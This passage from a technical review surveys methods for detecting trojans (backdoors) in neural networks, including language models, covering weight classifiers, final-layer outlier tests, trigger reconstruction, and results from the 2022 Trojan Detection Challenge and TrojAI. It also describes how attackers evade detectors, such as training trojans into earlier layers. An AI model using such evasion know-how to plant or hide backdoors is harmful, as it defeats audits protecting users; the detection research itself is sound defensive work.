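The weight-inspection version of this design trains the classifier on the layer statistics that Reese and colleagues describe. These include averages, extremes, skewness (how lopsided the distribution of weights is) and kurtosis (how heavy its tails are). Some detectors compute them separately for each channel within a layer. The classifier can be a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

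Singular values describe structure that such summaries miss. One feature derived from them is the stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared value. A matrix with singular values of 2, 2, 2 and 2 stretches its inputs equally in four directions and has a stable rank of 16/4 = 4. If one value grows to 6, the stable rank drops to 48/36, or about 1.3, because one direction now dominates. The weights of a convolutional layer form a four-dimensional block, which the examiner must first flatten into a matrix, and different ways of flattening it give different singular values. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports that similar features of weight updates perfectly separate clean and poisoned add-ons for three families of language models.

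The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives ∂²L/∂w_i∂w_j, where L is the network's loss, a measure of its error, and w_i and w_j are weights. Its eigenvalues describe how sharply the loss curves as the weights move in different directions. A trojan can change this curvature because the weights must also implement the trojan. Computing the loss requires running the network on labeled inputs, so a detector that uses the Hessian does not rely on weight inspection alone.

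It is unclear why these features work. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that the average size of the weights did not distinguish trojaned image classifiers from clean ones at all in TrojAI data, even though a trojaned network has to react strongly to a small trigger and might therefore be expected to have larger weights. A random forest that received the size of every layer separately classified 64% of unseen networks correctly, so the sizes do contain some information about the trojan, but not as a simple overall increase.

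### Linear weight classification

Huster and colleagues then dropped the summaries and gave the classifier the weights themselves. Their question was whether a weighted sum of a network's parameters is enough to separate trojaned networks from clean ones. The method has several steps:

1. If all the networks were fine-tuned from one public network, subtract that reference model's weights. A weight that went from 0.50 to 0.53 becomes 0.03.
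2. Divide each tensor (a block of weights, such as one layer's matrix) by its standard deviation.
3. Train a small classifier on each tensor separately and keep the 25 tensors whose classifiers do best on held-out networks.
4. For networks trained from random starting weights, sort the values within each tensor.
5. Keep the 1,000 positions whose values, taken one at a time, best separate the two groups.
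6. Fit a logistic regression, which gives the probability of a trojan as 1/(1 + exp(−(w·x + b))), where x is the list of 1,000 values and w and b are what the regression learns.

Subtraction alone only shifts the origin, so it doesn't affect whether a plane can separate the groups. It matters when combined with the division, which then rescales what fine-tuning changed instead of the much larger weights that all the networks share.

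Selecting tensors keeps the largest ones from dominating. A normalization layer may have 64 values and a word embedding table 20 million, and a tensor that large will contain some weights that look informative by chance. With 50 clean and 50 trojaned networks, the best of ten million independent, uninformative weights would reach an AUROC of about 0.8 on those same networks by chance. This may partly explain why the method generally needs about 50 training networks.

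Sorting the weights removes the effect of the arbitrary order of hidden units. Suppose a network has two inputs and two hidden units. Unit A has incoming weights of 2 and −1 and an outgoing weight of 3, while unit B has incoming weights of 0 and 4 and an outgoing weight of −2. Listing B before A doesn't change what the network computes, as long as the outgoing weights switch places too. But the flattened first layer changes from (2, −1, 0, 4) to (0, 4, 2, −1), and a classifier that compares the two lists position by position finds a difference at every position. A layer of 64 units has 64!, or about 10^89, equivalent orders, and training from random weights is equally likely to produce any of them. After sorting, both lists become (−1, 0, 2, 4). Each position then has the same meaning across networks, so in a tensor of 1,000 weights, the 990th value is always roughly the 99th percentile.

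However, sorting erases the original position of each weight. These positions are informative in networks fine-tuned from the same reference model, because such networks mostly inherit its order. Huster and colleagues compared the two versions on fine-tuned networks from TrojAI and on networks from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition whose networks were trained from random weights.

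| Images | Architecture | Starting weights | AUROC, unsorted | AUROC, sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Small convolutional network | Random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | Random | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet | Random | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| German traffic signs | Vision transformer | Random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Street scenes | MobileNet | Pretrained | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Street scenes | ResNet | Pretrained | 1.00 | 0.80 |
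| Street scenes | Vision transformer | Pretrained | 0.98 | 0.81 |

The pattern fits the explanation except in the CIFAR-100 networks, which also started from random weights but which the classifier separated perfectly without sorting. Perhaps the trojans there shifted most of a tensor's weights in the same direction, in which case the classifier could detect the shift from weights at any position.

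A classifier trained on examples might learn to recognize only the triggers in those examples. To test this, Huster and colleagues trained 400 networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, using a faint checkerboard as the trigger in some and a watermark in others. Both triggers worked every time without reducing accuracy. The detector was trained on clean networks and one kind of trojan, then tested on the other kind. With sorting, its AUROC for two architectures was 0.83 and 0.97 when trained on watermarks, and 1.00 and 0.99 when trained on checkerboards. Without sorting, it was between 0.45 and 0.63.

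So the sorted weights contain some sign of tampering that does not depend on the trigger. But one team made all 400 networks, using the same data and the same two architectures. In a TrojAI round where the test networks differed more from the training networks, the method did no better than chance.

Sorting is crude because it discards more than the order of the units. Reese and colleagues describe a neural network that takes whole weight matrices as input and is built so that reordering the units cannot change its output. On small malware detectors, it achieved an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.67 for histograms of the weights. But its memory use grows quickly, and a graphics card with 24 gigabytes could not handle ten layers of 1,000 by 1,000 weights.

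### A test of the final layer

Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021), in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, proposed a weight test that does not need a collection of networks, because it compares the labels within one network. In the final layer of a classifier, each label i has its own row of weights W_i, and the label's score is W_i z, where z is the list of activations from the layer before. When the network trains on an image, the row changes by

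W_i ← W_i + η(y_i − ŷ_i)z,

where η is a small step size, y_i is 1 if the image has label i and 0 otherwise, and ŷ_i is the probability that the network gave to label i. The factor in parentheses is positive only for images labeled i. In most architectures the activations in z are never negative. A row therefore grows on images of its own class and shrinks on all others.

Poisoning changes this for the target label, t. The attacker adds the trigger to images from every class and labels them all t, so the weights in row t also grow for the features of stop signs, yield signs and every other class. They should therefore be larger on average than the weights in other rows.

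Fields and colleagues look for such a row with Dixon's Q test, a standard check for a single outlier in a small sample. Q is the gap between the largest value and the next largest, divided by the whole range. Suppose that a network has five labels whose rows add up to 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.3 and 6.4. Then

Q = (6.4 − 2.3) / (6.4 − 1.9) = 4.1 / 4.5 ≈ 0.91.

For five values, the critical value at 95% confidence is 0.71, so the fifth label is an outlier and the likely target. Fields and colleagues use row averages instead of sums, which gives the same Q because every row has the same number of weights.

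They tried the test on 174 trojaned and 502 clean networks from TrojAI. For patch triggers, a cutoff of 0.38 missed 2% of the trojaned networks and falsely flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. For photo filters, the miss rate at a 9% false-alarm rate is 2% in the paper's text but 16% in its table. The team also chose these cutoffs knowing which networks were trojaned. The published critical values can be used without data from other networks, but they assume that a clean network's row averages follow a normal distribution, and Reese and colleagues note that the natural variation differs between architectures and datasets.

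The test missed a trojaned age classifier. The attack had raised the target label's row, as the theory predicts, but that row had started unusually low and did not become an outlier. Comparing the network with its clean version revealed the change, so an auditor with a suitable reference model could have caught it.

Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, repeated the test on 1,200 trojaned and 210 clean image classifiers covering a wider range of architectures and attacks. The test caught 64% of the trojans and falsely flagged 11% of the clean networks, even after they tuned the cutoff for each architecture and dataset. Detection varied widely by architecture. In one experiment with varied patches, the test caught all 72 trojans in GoogLeNet networks and none of the 72 in a variant of ResNet-18.

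This is partly because a label's score also includes an offset, or bias, b_i. An attack can succeed by raising b_t without changing the row average, or by changing only the weights in the row that respond to the trigger. Yu and colleagues therefore computed 62 indicators from the final layer, including each row's length, variance, bias and angle to the other rows. With the best indicators for each architecture and dataset, their detector caught 97% of the trojans and falsely flagged about 1% of the clean networks, taking about a millisecond per network. On the same networks, Neural Cleanse caught 45% and FeatureRE 44%, with more false alarms.

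The detector's own developers measured these figures. They had chosen its indicators and cutoffs using 864 trojaned and 160 clean networks, so the method again depended on a collection of labeled networks. When they left a random half of the attacks out of that collection for each architecture and dataset, the detector still caught 88% of trojans in CIFAR-10 networks and at least 96% elsewhere.

Detectors that examine a single layer are also easy to evade. Yu and colleagues froze the final layer of a clean network and trained the trojan into the earlier layers. Detection fell to 12% on CIFAR-10 and 2.5% on traffic signs, while freezing the layer lowered clean accuracy by only 2 to 3 points and attack success by 8 to 9 points. Fields and colleagues had tried a gentler evasion that penalized a high average in the target row during training. It hid the outlier but left a conspicuous cluster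 of slightly negative weights in that row.

### A probability without a trigger

A weight classifier outputs a probability that the network is trojaned, such as 93%. It does not produce a trigger that the auditor could add to an image to make the network fail, or identify which behavior is wrong. Reese and colleagues count this among the main weaknesses of weight analysis compared with trigger reconstruction. A supplier accused based on that probability can reply that the network is merely unusual, and the auditor cannot demonstrate the failure.

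The usefulness of the number also depends on how common trojans are. Suppose 1 in 100 networks on a download site is trojaned, and an auditor scans 10,000 of them with Yu and colleagues' detector. It would flag about 97 of the 100 trojaned networks and, at a false-alarm rate of 0.95%, about 94 of the 9,900 clean ones. Only about half of the flagged networks would be trojaned. On a larger set of networks, the false-alarm rate was 4.2%, which would lower that share to 19%.

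Linear weight classification resembles a statistical malware classifier, which computes features of a file, such as how random its bytes look and which system functions it imports, and checks whether they resemble those of known malware. Both methods are fast and work without anyone understanding the file or network, but they fail when new malware or trojans stop resembling the old ones. The successes of linear weight classification show that trojans often leave statistical traces in the weights, but not that anyone can read weights the way a programmer reads code and recognizes a line such as the "let_me_in" comparison in sudo.

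The final-layer test comes a little closer to reading the weights, because it rests on an argument for why the target row should grow and it names the suspected label. It is still a handwritten rule for one suspicious pattern. *Weight Oracles* (2026) describes a more ambitious attempt, in which a language model learns to read the weights of tiny networks with about 2,000 parameters. Without specific training in finding trojans, one version had an AUROC of 0.97 on the easiest kind of trojan and 0.50, which is chance, on a stealthy kind. Another version scored 0.77 on the stealthy kind but only 0.89 on the easiest.

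The missing evidence matters less if the weight test is only a first step. Reese and colleagues suggest screening networks by their weights and then checking the suspicious ones with trigger reconstruction. A weight test that identifies the target label would help most, since Neural Cleanse would then need to search only that label instead of every label.

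## Blind competitions: the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge and TrojAI

In most of the experiments described so far, the researchers trained the test networks themselves and knew which ones contained trojans. Fields and colleagues could therefore choose their cutoffs already knowing the answers. Comparisons with rival methods are also hard to trust. For example, ABS's scores dropped when K-Arm's developers ran it.

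In a blind competition, the organizers choose the attacks and withhold the labels, so entrants can't use those labels to set their detection cutoffs. Each team also tunes its own method. Entrants still have an advantage over an ordinary buyer of a network, because they usually receive labeled networks from the same source as the ones they are tested on. They can also submit many times and keep their best score.

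### The 2022 challenge

Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023), in *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, describe a competition they ran at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, in 2022. It attracted 193 teams, of which 70 submitted entries. There were four tracks and a final round:

- In the detection track, entrants scored each hidden network by how likely it was to contain a trojan.
- In the target label track, every network contained a trojan, and entrants had to name the label that the trigger produced.
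- In the trigger synthesis track, entrants had to mark which part of the image the trigger patch covered.
- In the evasion track, entrants switched sides and trained trojaned networks that would escape detection.
- In the final round, entrants tried to detect trojans made with one of the best methods from the evasion track.

The detection track used 3,000 networks, half of them trojaned. The organizers divided them equally into training, validation and test sets, and equally among four data sources: handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 labels) and German traffic signs. Networks for the same source shared an architecture. For each source, entrants therefore had 250 labeled networks that closely resembled the ones they had to classify. They could use the original images but were not allowed to train more trojaned networks, which would have favored teams with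 more computing power.

Mazeika and colleagues made these trojans harder to find than usual. They fine-tuned clean networks to add the trojans and penalized differences from the original networks. They also trained each network to ignore patterns that only resembled its trigger, so a search that came close to the trigger would gain little. Half the triggers were small patches of random noise, and the other half were noise patterns blended into the whole image, which no small patch can reproduce.

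The organizers ran Neural Cleanse, MNTD and ABS as baselines. The table compares them with the top three entries. "Overlap" is the area shared by the predicted and true patches, divided by the total area they cover together.

| Task | Top three entries | Neural Cleanse | MNTD | ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection (AUROC) | 0.9998, 0.9996, 0.995 | 0.737 | 0.634 | 0.629 |
| Target label (accuracy) | 98.6%, 96.2%, 95.5% | 55.7% | 28.6% | 41.6% |
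| Trigger synthesis (overlap) | 28.4%, 28.1%, 11.1% | 6.6% | 5.5% | Not run |
| Final round (AUROC) | 1.000, 1.000, 0.997 | 0.603 | 0.498 | 0.490 |

The winning detector's AUROC of 0.9998 means that it misranked only about 50 of the 250,000 possible pairs of one trojaned and one clean network (the test set had 500 of each). MNTD averaged 0.97 in its developers' experiments but scored 0.634 in the competition, which shows how much a detector's performance depends on who makes the trojans.

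Entrants had much more trouble locating the trigger. The best entry's predictions had an average overlap with the true trigger of slightly less than one third, measured as the pixels the two share divided by the pixels they cover together. A square of 4 by 4 pixels predicted two pixels too far to the right would score exactly one third. Mazeika and colleagues caution that a perfect score may not be achievable, since an attack can accidentally create additional working triggers, but they had trained the networks to respond only to the intended one. An auditor using the winning methods could therefore have identified a trojaned network and its target label with near certainty, but could have located the trigger only roughly.

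A team from the company Exness won the detection track mainly by inspecting parameters. It computed simple statistics for each layer's weights and trained simple regression models on them. Mazeika and colleagues report that this worked well for the digit and CIFAR networks, but they don't say whether it worked for the traffic-sign networks. Most winning teams used different methods for different data sources. Exness also used trigger reconstruction for part of its work, so its score of 0.9998 may not come from weight inspection alone.

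Specialists got better results from trigger reconstruction than the baselines suggest. A team from Purdue and Rutgers universities combined two reconstruction methods, K-Arm and PixelBackdoor, and correctly identified 96.2% of the target labels, compared with 55.7% for Neural Cleanse. It also came within 0.3 points of the best overlap score. The HRI team, which won both of these tracks and came third in detection, also used trigger reconstruction as part of its approach. The gap between 0.9998 and 0.737 in the detection track is therefore mostly between tuned and older methods, and we can conclude little from it about whether weights or behavior provide better evidence.

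### Trojans built to evade detection

In the evasion track, each entrant trained 200 trojaned digit classifiers. The organizers specified the trigger and target label for each network and required an attack success rate above 97%. Their server then trained MNTD on some of the submitted networks and some clean ones, and tested it on the rest. The server also ran two fixed detectors, one for unusual accuracy and one for unusual responses to incorrect triggers. An entry's score was the highest AUROC among the three detectors, so lower was better.

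Ordinary trojans scored 0.941 and the organizers' own evasive trojans 0.739. The three best entries scored 0.493, 0.526 and 0.542. The scoring rule was flawed because it rewarded entrants for pushing the AUROC of the fixed tests below 0.5. A defender can reverse a test's verdicts, so a fixed test with an AUROC of 0.3 is as useful as one with 0.7. Mazeika and colleagues report that the winning entries still beat the baselines after allowing for this. MNTD did no better than chance on the winning entries, even though it had trained on examples of the same attack.

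For the final round, the organizers used the method of the second-place team, NJUST, to train 1,000 digit networks, half of them trojaned. All three baseline detectors did worse on these networks than on the organizers' own evasive trojans, but two entrants separated the trojaned networks from the clean ones perfectly. One of them, a team from Indiana University Bloomington (IUB), fed each network's parameters to a deep time-series classifier. Such classifiers normally find patterns in signals that change over time, but they can process any long list of numbers.

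This result goes against the lesson from software implants. The attackers had removed the behavioral differences that MNTD relied on, and the two trigger reconstruction baselines also mostly failed, but the trojans were still detectable in the weights. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that it may be hard to insert a trojan without greatly affecting the parameters, which they call good news for defenders.

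However, the evasion track scored entrants only against detectors that run the network, so entrants had no incentive to hide traces in the weights. An attacker who expects weight inspection may hide them better, as Yu and colleagues did by freezing the final layer of their networks. The competition's networks were also tiny digit classifiers. Finally, a classifier like IUB's has to learn from labeled examples, which a defender facing a new attack will not have.

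### How TrojAI tested detectors

TrojAI covered many more kinds of networks than the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge. IARPA contracted four teams, led by ARM, the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), Peraton and SRI International, each working with university researchers or other partners. NIST ran the test server, and teams outside the program could also submit detectors to its public leaderboard.

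In each round, NIST published a labeled training set of networks and kept the test and holdout sets secret. Teams uploaded their detectors as containers, files that bundle a program with all the software it needs. A server ran each container on the test set without an internet connection and posted the score. Because teams could submit about twice a day, they might gradually have learned what worked on the test set. The holdout set let NIST check for this.

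According to Reese and colleagues, NIST did not send the test networks to the teams because researchers might then have solved the problem by examining individual networks by hand, and the program's goal was to develop automatic tools. Withholding the networks made the scores more comparable, but it means that TrojAI's weight inspection scores are for statistical methods and don't show whether a skilled person with plenty of time could work out what a network's weights do.

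The testers built 19,264 networks between 2020 and 2024, about half of them trojaned. The early rounds used classifiers of artificial street signs. Later rounds covered sentiment classification, recognition of names in text, question answering, object detection, malware and network-traffic classification, simple game-playing agents and language models. The smallest had a few small layers, and the largest had 9 billion parameters.

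The triggers also became more varied. In the image rounds, some colored polygons worked only on one type of sign, in one position or in one color. To teach the network such a condition, the testers also put the polygon on other signs and kept the correct labels. In object detection, a trigger could make the network miss an object, report one that wasn't there, or misplace the box around an object. The labeled training sets also shrank, from 1,000 networks in the first round to 12 in the first language-model round, because the program's organizers wanted detectors that could work with few examples.

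### Scores on the same rounds

The table gives the highest AUROC that Reese and colleagues list for weight inspection in rounds 9 to 19, and the highest in their table of trigger reconstruction results. The size column is the storage for the whole round divided by the number of networks, so it is approximate.

| Round | Task | Labeled training networks | Size per network | Weight inspection | Listed under trigger reconstruction |
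|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Three text tasks | 210 | 250 MB | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| 10 | Object detection | 144 | 150 MB | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image classification | 288 | 145 MB | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| 12 | Malware in PDF files | 120 | 0.2 MB | 0.99 | None |
| 13 | Object detection | 121 | 295 MB | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Game-playing agents | 238 | 0.3 MB | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | 120 | 570 MB | 0.97 | None |
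| 16 | Game-playing agents | 222 | 70 MB | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 17 | Malware in Android apps | 120 | 8 MB | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 18 | Network traffic | 48 | 60 MB | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| 19 | Language models | 12 | 12,700 MB | None | 1.00 |

Several entries in the last column come from methods that do not reconstruct a trigger. In rounds 14 and 16, the agents had to cross a small world that contained lava. SRI measured how strongly small changes in an agent's observations affected its choices and its estimate of future reward. Lava made a clean agent more likely to turn away, but often did not have this effect on a trojaned one. SRI then trained a classifier on these measurements, which makes the method closer to MNTD than to Neural Cleanse. The entries for rounds 17 and 18 are also SRI's, and Reese and colleagues describe no reconstruction method for malware or network traffic.

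Two methods had perfect scores in round 19, and both worked by running the language models. BAIT searches for the attacker's target sentence, and a method from SRI looked for word sequences that a model had memorized unusually well. The hidden test set contained only 12 models, and the trojans were fairly easy to find. Reese and colleagues give the example of the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer". Fine-tuning had repeated the phrase so often that a trojaned model given the word "mercury" would always supply the other two words. The testers later switched to target behaviors with no fixed wording, such as answering a question correctly and then advertising a related product.

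This leaves rounds 9, 10, 11 and 13 for comparing weight inspection with trigger reconstruction. The round 9 comparison is probably unfair to weight inspection, because its score of 0.77 comes from an SRI method based on histograms of the weights. That method scored 0.88 in round 10 and 0.68 in round 11, while linear weight classification scored 0.96 and 0.99 in the same rounds. No score for linear weight classification is listed for round 9.

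Weight inspection tied with trigger reconstruction in round 10 and was ahead in round 11, though probably by less than the gap between 0.99 and 0.86 suggests. Another SRI method, which ran the networks on triggered images and examined the gradients of their weights, scored 0.90. The best result from any team other than the developers of linear weight classification was 0.96.

The order reversed in round 13, where the best reconstruction method scored 0.93, ICSI's layer statistics scored 0.75, and linear weight classification scored 0.52, or 0.56 with its best settings. SRI scored 0.76 with another behavioral test, which counted how often a network mistook objects of one class for another when candidate triggers were present.

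Earlier rounds offer less direct evidence. Purdue's reconstruction methods had AUROCs between 0.90 and 0.94 in each of the first nine rounds, so they performed more consistently than weight inspection did later. In round 8, the question-answering round, Purdue and ICSI were close. Their best cross-entropies on the test set were 0.307 for Purdue and 0.328 for ICSI, where lower is better and guessing 50% every time gives 0.693. On the holdout set, ICSI was slightly ahead, with 0.399 against Purdue's 0.412. ICSI worked mainly on weight statistics, although Reese and colleagues do not specify which method produced that submission. They also identify only some of the scores in the table as leaderboard results, so differences of a few hundredths mean little.

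### ODSCAN and object detectors

ODSCAN, developed by researchers at Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts, won round 13. Object detectors are harder to search for triggers than image classifiers. A detector assigns a class and a confidence to many candidate boxes in every picture and reports only those with high confidence. A scanner has to search over which class of object the trigger affects, which class it produces, where to paste the patch and which boxes will change. Scanners such as Neural Cleanse and ABS needed about 50 hours per network, while round 10 allowed 10 minutes.

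ODSCAN narrows the search in several steps:

1. It runs the network on a few clean images and selects the pairs of classes that an attack is most likely to involve.
2. For each pair, it pastes a candidate patch near an object and adjusts the patch for a few steps, trying to change all the candidate boxes to the target class at once.
3. It checks which boxes have become unusually confident in the target class, drops the others, and continues with those that remain. It repeats this selection as the search goes on.
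4. It tests the finished patch on images and decides whether the network is trojaned.

The third step eliminates most of the computation, because a patch mainly affects the boxes around it, and boxes that respond early are the most promising. The scan takes a few hundred seconds.

Some trojans respond only to a patch of a particular shape and pattern, so an approximate reconstruction may not trigger them. The triggers in these rounds were polygons, so ODSCAN describes the patch with a function that can produce only polygons. This limits the search to the kind of shape an attacker would have used, and because the corners can move smoothly, the search can still follow gradients.

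Deciding whether an object detector is trojaned is difficult because patches can fool clean detectors too. ODSCAN can find patches that succeed on more than half of the images with a clean detector, while its reconstruction of a real trigger often succeeds on only 50% to 70%. It therefore also uses the network's confidence in the altered boxes.

The ODSCAN paper reports tests on 594 networks from rounds 10 and 13, 290 of them trojaned. ODSCAN's average detection accuracy was 0.94, compared with 0.61 for six methods that the paper adapted from image classification. ODSCAN also ranked first in the blind evaluation for round 13, with an AUROC of 0.926 against about 0.76 for the runner-up. In round 10 it scored 0.951 and came second to a customized version of itself.

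### Why the two competitions favored different methods

Weight inspection looks nearly perfect in the 2022 challenge, but Reese and colleagues call trigger reconstruction "arguably the most successful approach" in TrojAI's rounds, especially as the networks grew. They think weight inspection takes little compute but is much less effective on large, complex architectures.

Part of the explanation is how closely the labeled examples resembled the hidden networks. In the 2022 challenge, entrants had 250 labeled networks for each architecture, all trained on the same data. TrojAI provided 72 per architecture in round 10 and 96 in round 11, and weight inspection did well in both rounds. Round 13 provided about 40 for each of three architectures and mixed several datasets. ODSCAN argues that round 10 favored classifiers trained on examples because it had only two architectures and one dataset.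 The scores support this argument, though ODSCAN's developers had an interest in making it.

The number of labeled networks can't fully explain why linear weight classification failed in round 13, because round 15 also provided only 40 per architecture and the method still scored 0.97. The variety of datasets and triggers in round 13 is a more likely cause. Reese and colleagues suggest that different kinds of triggers may leave different traces in the weights, in which case a classifier has no single pattern to learn.

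Network size also seems to affect detection. ICSI kept the dataset and type of trigger fixed and found that detection from weights became less accurate as the networks grew. One explanation is that a large network has many parameters that contribute little to its main task. A trojan can then consist of tiny changes to many weights, whereas a small network requires larger individual changes. The networks in the 2022 challenge averaged about 7.5 MB, roughly a fortieth the size of those in round 13.

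But ICSI's finding has another possible explanation. A larger network gives the classifier more features to learn from, so it needs more labeled examples to avoid learning accidental patterns. The TrojAI scores also don't closely follow network size. Weight inspection scored 0.97 on the question-answering networks in round 15, which were the largest with a weight inspection score, at about 570 MB. The network-traffic classifiers in round 18 were about a tenth of that size, but weight inspection scored 0.72 on them, perhaps because there were only 48 labeled examples.

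Reese and colleagues also stress the difference between fine-tuned networks and those trained from scratch. Weight inspection is much easier when the auditor can subtract a shared public model, and they say trigger reconstruction works better on networks trained from scratch. This difference may help explain the results in rounds 10 and 11, but not the contrast between the 2022 challenge and round 13. The networks in the 2022 challenge had no common starting point, while those in round 13 came from public pretrained models.

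The way the 2022 challenge trained its networks may also have helped. The organizers created each trojaned network by training a clean one further. If the clean networks in the test did not get similar extra training, a classifier could have earned part of its score by detecting that training instead of the trojan.

The scores suggest that weight inspection works when an auditor has many labeled networks similar to the suspect one. Trigger reconstruction depends less on such a collection, although Mazeika and colleagues note that it still benefits from tuning. However, it requires assumptions about the trigger. Trigger reconstruction worked in round 13 because ODSCAN's developers had built a search specifically for object detectors. Reese and colleagues say that the teams had to do substantial work of this kind for every new domain.

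Reconstruction is usually slower than weight analysis, but not always. ICSI's weight-statistics method processed all of round 12 in about 10 minutes. Round 13 took more than 34 hours because ICSI extracted many more features and computed singular values for many large matrices. That averages about 11 minutes for each of the 185 networks in the test set, at least as long as ODSCAN needed.

### Combining detectors

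Combining detectors should help if they miss different trojans. In two studies, the TrojAI testers combined the probabilities that submitted detectors had already produced, fitting the combination on the test set and evaluating it on the holdout set.

The first study covered rounds 1 to 9. It combined the best submissions using two kinds of regression, one that gives many detectors a weight of zero and a more complex one called a support vector machine. On the test set, one of the combinations beat every individual detector in all nine rounds, as expected, because the testers had fitted the combinations to the test set answers. On the holdout set, a combination won in only five rounds. In round 3, the better combination had a lower cross-entropy than the best individual detector (0.171 versus 0.293). In round 8, the best individual detector had the lower cross-entropy (0.399 versus 0.483).

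The testers concluded that the best single detectors were more reliable than the combinations. They thought the combinations had probably overfitted the test set, and that many of the detectors made the same mistakes. The average correlation between two detectors' outputs was between 0.68 and 0.87, depending on the round and set of networks. Such correlation is to be expected because many of the submissions were successive versions of one team's program.

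The second study examined only rounds 3 and 6 and used random forests. It reports more favorable results and also shows what happens when all the detectors come from one team. The figures are cross-entropies on the holdout set.

| Detectors combined | Round 3 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| All eligible detectors | 0.148 (17 detectors) | 0.203 (7 detectors) |
| A small selection from several teams | 0.149 (5 detectors) | 0.218 (4 detectors) |
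| Team A only | 0.295 | No eligible detectors |
| Team B only | 0.233 | 0.280 |
| Team C only | 0.380 | 0.329 |

A cross-entropy of 0.148 corresponds to giving the correct answer a probability of 86% every time, and 0.233 corresponds to 79%. In round 3, five detectors from three teams together did almost as well as all 17, so most of the benefit of combining detectors came from their variety rather than their number. The testers selected those five by grouping detectors that ranked the networks similarly, taking the best one from each group, and then removing any that contributed little. They also added detectors from one team by hand because the grouping had left it underrepresented.

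The two studies got opposite results on Round 6. Neither regression beat the best single detector's 0.296 on the holdout set, but the random forest did, at 0.203. Whether combining detectors helps therefore depends on how the auditor combines them, and two rounds are too few to show that random forests generally work. The testers also grouped detectors by team rather than by method, so the studies do not measure how much an auditor would gain by pairing weight inspection with trigger reconstruction.

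## Tests under changed conditions, and false alarms

In both competitions, entrants could study labeled networks from the same source as the hidden ones. A buyer usually doesn't know what data, settings or trigger an attacker might have used, so the buyer needs to know how well a detector works on networks unlike those its developers tuned it on.

### Running detectors on other rounds' networks

TrojAI's testers ran the detectors from each of image rounds 2, 3 and 4 on networks from the other two. All three rounds used classifiers of artificial street signs, but *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes differences between them. For round 3, the organizers added adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist images altered to fool it. In round 4, some triggers worked only in a particular position, and teams received 2 to 5 clean images instead of 10 to 20.

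These changes defeated many detectors. According to Reese and colleagues, Purdue's round 2 detectors worked well on round 2 networks, but their performance carried over only slightly to round 3 and poorly to round 4. None of Purdue's round 3 detectors worked well on round 4 either. A team from ARM and the University of California San Diego scored well in round 3 but poorly in the other two rounds.

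Some of Purdue's round 4 detectors did well on round 2 and reasonably well on round 3. Reese and colleagues count this as a success for the program because detectors were becoming more general. But by round 4, Purdue had already worked with the earlier networks. A buyer facing a new kind of attack is like someone using a round 2 detector on round 4 networks, which worked badly.

The testers also checked for overfitting within round 4. Three of Purdue's early submissions scored very well on the labeled training networks and poorly on the hidden ones. A later version did worse on the training networks but better on the hidden ones, and met the round's target. The testers found no sign that teams had tuned their detectors to the test set through repeated submissions, because the detectors did not score much better on the test set than on the holdout set.

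### Training settings

Detectors can also be sensitive to how the attacker trained the network. For each of the better detectors, the testers fitted a decision tree to predict from a network's settings whether the detector would classify it correctly, then calculated how much each setting contributed to the prediction. The table shows some results for the number of epochs (passes through the training data) and the learning rate (the size of each training step). The accuracy figures cover both clean and trojaned networks.

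| Round | Task | Setting and dividing value | Accuracy at lower values | Accuracy at higher values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Sentiment classification | Epochs, 94 | 89.4% | 81.4% |
| 9 | Three text tasks | Epochs, 26 | 83.6% | 97.3% |
| 10 | Object detection | Epochs, 4 | 94.1% | 74.5% |
| 13 | Object detection | Epochs, 51 | 82.3% | 75.8% |
| 22 | Windows malware | Epochs, 5 | 53.8% | 57.5% |
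| 9 | Three text tasks | Learning rate, 0.00003 | 82.8% | 86.0% |
| 10 | Object detection | Learning rate, 0.0000003 | 67.6% | 85.5% |
| 22 | Windows malware | Learning rate, 0.001 | 61.0% | 50.0% |

Detection was worse with longer training in three of these rounds and better in the other two, although the 97.3% in round 9 is based on only 75 verdicts. The learning rate had no consistent effect either. A buyer therefore couldn't use these settings to predict whether a detector would be more or less reliable.

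The testers did not vary most of the settings independently, so some of the differences may have other causes. The samples of networks were also small. The roughly 10,000 verdicts in round 10 came from 70 detectors examining the same 144 networks. In round 4, about 300 networks represented some 900 million possible combinations of settings.

Architecture and source data usually made little difference to how well the better detectors performed. However, teams had labeled examples of the same architectures, so this does not show that the detectors would work on a new architecture. An auditor can't train the linear weight classifier of Huster and colleagues at all without labeled examples of the suspect network's architecture.

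Round 13 gives a more direct comparison of the two approaches. Purdue's detectors, which reconstruct triggers, were insensitive to the type of background data and to nearly everything about the trigger. ICSI's detectors, which used weight statistics, were sensitive to the background data and to the trigger's color and number of sides. ICSI's detectors were also much less accurate overall, so it is hard to tell whether the weakness lies in weight inspection or in these particular detectors.

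### Training the trojan harder or more lightly

In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) varied how the trojaned networks were trained. They planted trojans in versions of RoBERTa, a small language network, that classified the sentiment of film reviews or detected hate speech. The trigger was a rare word, a whole sentence or an unusual sentence structure. "Moderate" training used typical settings and stopped once the trigger worked 70% of the time. "Aggressive" training used a higher learning rate and continued for 200 epochs. "Conservative" training used fewer poisoned examples and a lower learning rate, and stopped at the same 70% threshold as moderate training.

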